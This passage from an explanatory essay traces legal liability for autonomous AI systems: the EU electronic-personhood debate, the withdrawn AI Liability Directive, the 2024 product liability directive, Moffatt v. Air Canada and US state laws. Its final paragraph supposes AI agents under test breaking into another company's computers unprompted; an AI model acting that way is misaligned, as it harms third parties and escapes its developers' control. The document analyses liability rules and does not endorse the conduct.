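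Liability could also make the AI system itself more careful, according to an argument cited by Leibo and colleagues. Salib and Goldstein argued in 2024 that an AI system with property has something to lose, so the threat of a penalty could deter it. Chesterman had pointed out that a fine would change a system's behaviour only if it was programmed to maximise economic gain. The delivery robot would have to value the money in its account and connect losing it with passing too close to doorways. Whether it did would depend largely on the manufacturer, so what the manufacturer stands to lose would still matter.

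### Designs for a limited status

Several scholars have proposed a status between an object and a full legal person. Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, argued that both the Parliament and its critics confused legal personality with the narrower status of an agent whose acts create rights and duties in business. He noted that the European Union acted in law for almost two decades before it had legal personality. Robots could likewise have registration, insurance or money of their own without becoming persons. He accepted that robots nobody could hold to account were a real danger, but considered it an empirical question whether the law could control them. In the meantime, he suggested testing solutions in special zones like those the Japanese government had set up for robots.

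Pagallo wrote that the law could still hold large technology companies accountable for what their AI systems do. However, one of the models he mentioned is the Roman *peculium*, a sum of money or property that the head of a household gave to a slave or a son to do business with. Leibo and colleagues explain that the owner's liability was limited to the value of this fund, and they propose a "digital peculium" of registered capital or insurance for AI agents. If it copied the Roman limit, a digital peculium of €200,000 would leave the pedestrian in the illustration €800,000 short, just as an electronic person with the same fund would. Liability can therefore be shielded without legal personality. The cap would limit the owner's liability, and Leibo and colleagues do not say whether it would protect the manufacturer too.

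Schirmer (2019), in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, proposed partial legal capacity, a status that already exists in German law. For example, a company still being set up can sign contracts needed for its formation, but cannot yet do everything a registered company can. Schirmer feared that full legal personhood for robots would require lawmakers to justify every human right they withheld, whereas partial capacity would require them to justify each right they granted. He regarded today's autonomous systems as sophisticated servants that act on someone else's behalf, and thought the status could help with contracts and even criminal law. He did not say whether the manufacturer would remain liable for accidents.

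Teubner's *Digital Personhood* (2018) went further and used limited legal personality to extend a company's liability. A software agent would count as a legal person so that its misconduct could itself be a breach of duty "for which the company must stand". In the case of the doorway habit, the pedestrian would have to show only that the robot had behaved wrongly, not that an employee had been careless. The rule applies to the company the agent acts for, here the courier company, and does not settle what the manufacturer owes.

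Teubner proposed holding the whole group liable when people and machines work closely together. For networks of connected systems, he proposed a risk pool whose boundaries the law would set. A manufacturer might have to contribute to such a pool, but Teubner did not specify how large its share would be.

The Expert Group wanted much the same result as Teubner's rule for single agents, but without giving machines legal personality. A company that used a machine in place of a human helper should be liable for the machine as it would be for the helper. The experts would judge the machine by the standard for human helpers until machines did better than people, and then by the performance of comparable machines. The pedestrian could then argue that other delivery robots keep a safe distance from doorways.

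## How lawmakers and courts have assigned liability since 2018

### The Commission's response

The European Commission published its AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018, two weeks after Politico reported on the open letter. The strategy's plans for liability did not include electronic persons. The Commission accepted that advanced robots might act in ways nobody had envisaged when they were first put into operation. It promised guidance on the 1985 product liability directive and a report on gaps in liability law, both by the middle of 2019.

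In 2018, the European Commission's staff paper *Liability for emerging digital technologies* summarised the 2017 resolution as a call for updated liability rules for cars and robots, without mentioning its most disputed option, legal personality for robots. The paper left the detailed questions to the Expert Group, which advised against legal personality in 2019. Agence Europe's *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments'* said the Commission might well "turn a deaf ear" to the Parliament's earlier request.

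The signatories of the open letter wanted this outcome, but they may not have caused it. The Commission had been working on liability for new technologies since 2015, and Moedas had made no promise about electronic persons in 2017.

### The Parliament's change of mind

In October 2020 the Parliament itself decided against legal personality. Members adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). The rapporteur this time was Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party. Paragraph 7 of the resolution states that it is "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems", because harm from them nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

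Members still accepted the concern that had led to the 2017 proposal, that it could be very difficult or even impossible to trace a harmful action back to a particular human decision. But they now thought the law could get around this problem by holding liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk, a step missing from the 2017 recitals.

The resolution was again only a request to the Commission, but this time members attached a complete draft regulation. The draft was mainly about operators, those who control the use of a system and benefit from it. Operators of AI systems listed as high-risk would be strictly liable for harm from those systems and would have to carry insurance. Operators of other systems would be liable unless they could prove that they had not been at fault, for example by showing that they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed every update.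 Operators could not defend themselves in either case by arguing that the system had acted autonomously.

If delivery robots were on the list, the pedestrian could claim from the courier company without proving carelessness. If they were not, the company would have to show, among other things, that it had monitored its robots, which would be difficult if its staff had ignored several near misses.

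The draft also capped what an operator of a high-risk system would pay at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property, and several victims of one accident would have to share these sums. This is the kind of limited liability listed in paragraph 59(c) of the 2017 resolution, but the draft provided it without creating an electronic person. Under the cap, an operator would have paid the whole €1,000,000 loss in the earlier illustration, but not the full losses of three people injured as seriously in one accident.

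The cap would not have protected a separate manufacturer, because victims could still have sued it under product liability law. A court might have had to decide whether the cap applied to a manufacturer that ran its own robots. Under recital 10 of the draft, the new regulation would have taken priority over product liability law for such a company, but Article 2 preserved product liability claims against operators.

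### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission replied in September 2022 by proposing a new product liability directive and a directive on fault-based claims. The second, the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), would have made it easier for claimants to show that a defendant's carelessness caused the harm. This was much less than the Parliament had asked for, since it neither made operators strictly liable nor required insurance.

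If the courier company had broken a legal duty to monitor its robots, the pedestrian would still have had to prove that breach and prove that the robot's behaviour injured her. The court could then have presumed that poor monitoring led to the robot's behaviour, and the company could have tried to disprove this. For systems outside the high-risk category, the court would first have had to find that proving this link was excessively difficult for her. In high-risk cases, courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence.

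These rules would have helped where somebody had been careless but the AI system made the consequences hard to trace. They would not have helped if everybody had taken proper care and the robot had still picked up the doorway habit. In the Commission's consultation, consumer organisations, academic institutions and members of the public had strongly supported strict liability, while most businesses that responded considered it disproportionate. The Commission left the question to a later review, partly because the products that might justify strict liability were "not yet widely available". That reason has become weaker as companies have given AI agents more unsupervised work.

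The proposal never became law. In February 2025 the Commission put it on a list of planned withdrawals because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", Euronews (2025) reported. The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggested that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone is weak evidence. The Parliament's committee on the internal market and consumer protection also called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May 2025 and wanted it rejected, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

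The European Commission's formal notice withdrawing its AI liability proposal appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). On 3 December, an overwhelming majority of the Legal Affairs Committee, which had written the 2017 resolution, declined to seek a challenge to the withdrawal (Bertuzzi, *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, 2025). As the law firm Baker McKenzie points out, each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault.

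### What changes on 9 December 2026

The other 2022 proposal did become law, as the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It replaces the 1985 product liability directive for products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. As first published, it covered only products released after that date, and the old directive covered only those released before it, so neither covered products released on the day itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May 2026. The date of the accident does not matter, so if the delivery robot went on the market in 2025 and hits the pedestrian in 2027, the 1985 rules normally apply.

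The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or reaches the user over the internet. A company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a robot is liable if the software is defective.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. The European Union's lawmakers wrote in recital 32 that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This addresses cases like the doorway habit almost directly. In 2017 the Parliament had doubted that product liability could deal with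 robots that learn. Liability still requires a defect, but a robot that brushes past doorways on a busy pavement probably has one.

Manufacturers could previously escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. This was a good defence for robot manufacturers, because a robot acquires its habits after that point. Under the new directive, the defence fails if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can still send updates to a product keeps control of it. The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but the manufacturer in the earlier example would risk having to compensate the robots' victims if it did not issue the €200,000 update that could correct the doorway habit.

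The manufacturer has one important defence left, which is to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. It might argue that no test could have predicted the doorway habit. That would be harder to maintain after the first few near misses, because the relevant knowledge is no longer limited to what existed on the day of sale. Member states may keep existing rules that exclude this defence and introduce new ones for particular categories of product if the public interest justifies them.

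### Evidence and defendants

The pedestrian still bears the burden of proof, as she did under the 1985 directive, but the new directive lightens it. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can require the manufacturer to disclose its relevant evidence, such as the robot's records, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court must presume that the robot was defective. The court must also presume this if she shows that the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that an obvious malfunction caused the harm.

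A further presumption applies to complicated products. If proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the product is likely to be defective, or that the defect is a likely cause of her injury, and the court must then presume that point. She does not have to explain how an AI system works to show this difficulty. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption. The open letter's signatories had rejected the idea that damage by self-learning robots was impossible to prove, and these rules support their position more than anything in the letter did.

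Victims can sue the manufacturers of the robot and of a defective part. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Where neither exists in the EU, a company that stores and dispatches the product can be liable instead. A distributor, and in some cases an online marketplace, becomes liable if it cannot name a responsible company or its own supplier within a month. The rules for foreign manufacturers address the problem of finding a defendant in Europe that can pay, which electronic persons would have left open.

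Using the robot does not by itself put the courier company on the list. The company would count as a manufacturer if it had built the robot for its own use, or had substantially modified it without the manufacturer's consent and put it back into service. Otherwise, the pedestrian would have to bring any claim against the company under national law. If a defect and the company's carelessness both contributed to the accident, the manufacturer would still owe her full compensation, but could try to recover some of it from the company. But her own carelessness could reduce what she receives.

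Article 15 is the provision most relevant to the fear that electronic personhood would shield manufacturers from liability. It prevents contracts and national law from limiting or excluding liability under the directive towards an injured person, and the 1985 directive already contained a similar rule. A member state therefore could not release manufacturers from these claims by making robots electronic persons. The EU could still do so by amending its own law, and a member state could still reduce operators' liability under its national rules.

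### Harms the directive does not cover

The directive entitles people to compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The 1985 directive excluded property damage below €500, which might have ruled out a claim for the pedestrian's phone, but the new one has no such threshold.

Under the directive, companies cannot claim for their own losses, and nobody can claim for property used only for work. Nor can anyone claim for a purely financial loss, a breach of privacy or an act of discrimination. If an AI agent wrongly rejects someone's loan application or spends their savings on the wrong shares, the victim has to rely on other law. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have covered any type of damage or victim, but it would still have required fault.

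The new directive does not make insurance compulsory, so victims may also go uncompensated if the manufacturer is insolvent. Member states may compensate them through a fund, preferably one without public money, but they do not have to. A compensation fund for robots, which was option (b) in the 2017 resolution, therefore remains optional nearly ten years later.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A 2024 Canadian case concerned the kind of financial loss that the EU directive does not cover. Jake Moffatt wanted to fly to Toronto after his grandmother's death. Air Canada's website chatbot told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. But the airline's policy, posted elsewhere on the site, ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

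In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a description that many news reports attributed to Air Canada itself. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website.

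The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. This is fault liability, and Moffatt won because the airline owed its customers that care whatever tool it used to inform them. If the chatbot had been an electronic person with sole liability and no money, he would have received nothing. The decision does not bind other courts, and the tribunal did not have to consider whether a company that had taken every reasonable precaution would be liable.

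### Personality as an open question in Britain

In a July 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, raised legal personality for AI systems as a possible, if radical, option. The Commission was concerned that an AI system could cause harm for which no existing person is liable. It also noted the danger that developers would use such systems as liability shields, and it did not recommend the change. The paper shows that lawyers outside the EU institutions still take the question seriously, for much the same reason as the Parliament did in 2017.

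### Laws against AI personhood in the United States

Several American states have rejected legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a short law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and the natural environment. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids public authorities to grant or recognise such personhood. These laws prevent AI personhood from becoming a liability shield, but they don't determine who pays when an AI system causes harm. A victim in Idaho still has to find a defendant under the ordinary rules.

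As introduced in 2025, Ohio's House Bill 469 would deny AI systems legal personhood and make their owners or users responsible for the harm they cause. Developers and manufacturers would be liable for defects under product liability principles. The pedestrian would have a clear claim against the courier company, but to recover from the manufacturer she would still have to prove a defect.

Other laws restrict what defendants can argue and do not mention personhood. Under Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, a business accused of breaking certain consumer protection laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, goes further. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the system did so autonomously. The European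 Parliament wanted a similar rule for operators in 2020, but California's law expressly includes developers. It does not make them strictly liable, and they can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it.

Suppose a developer in California is testing AI agents, and the agents break into another company's computers without being told to. If that company sued, the developer could not defend itself by saying the agents had acted autonomously. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. The other company would also have to show that the developer's choices, such as weak safeguards, led to actions the agents took on their own. In 2017 the Parliament expected proving this connection to be the difficult part.
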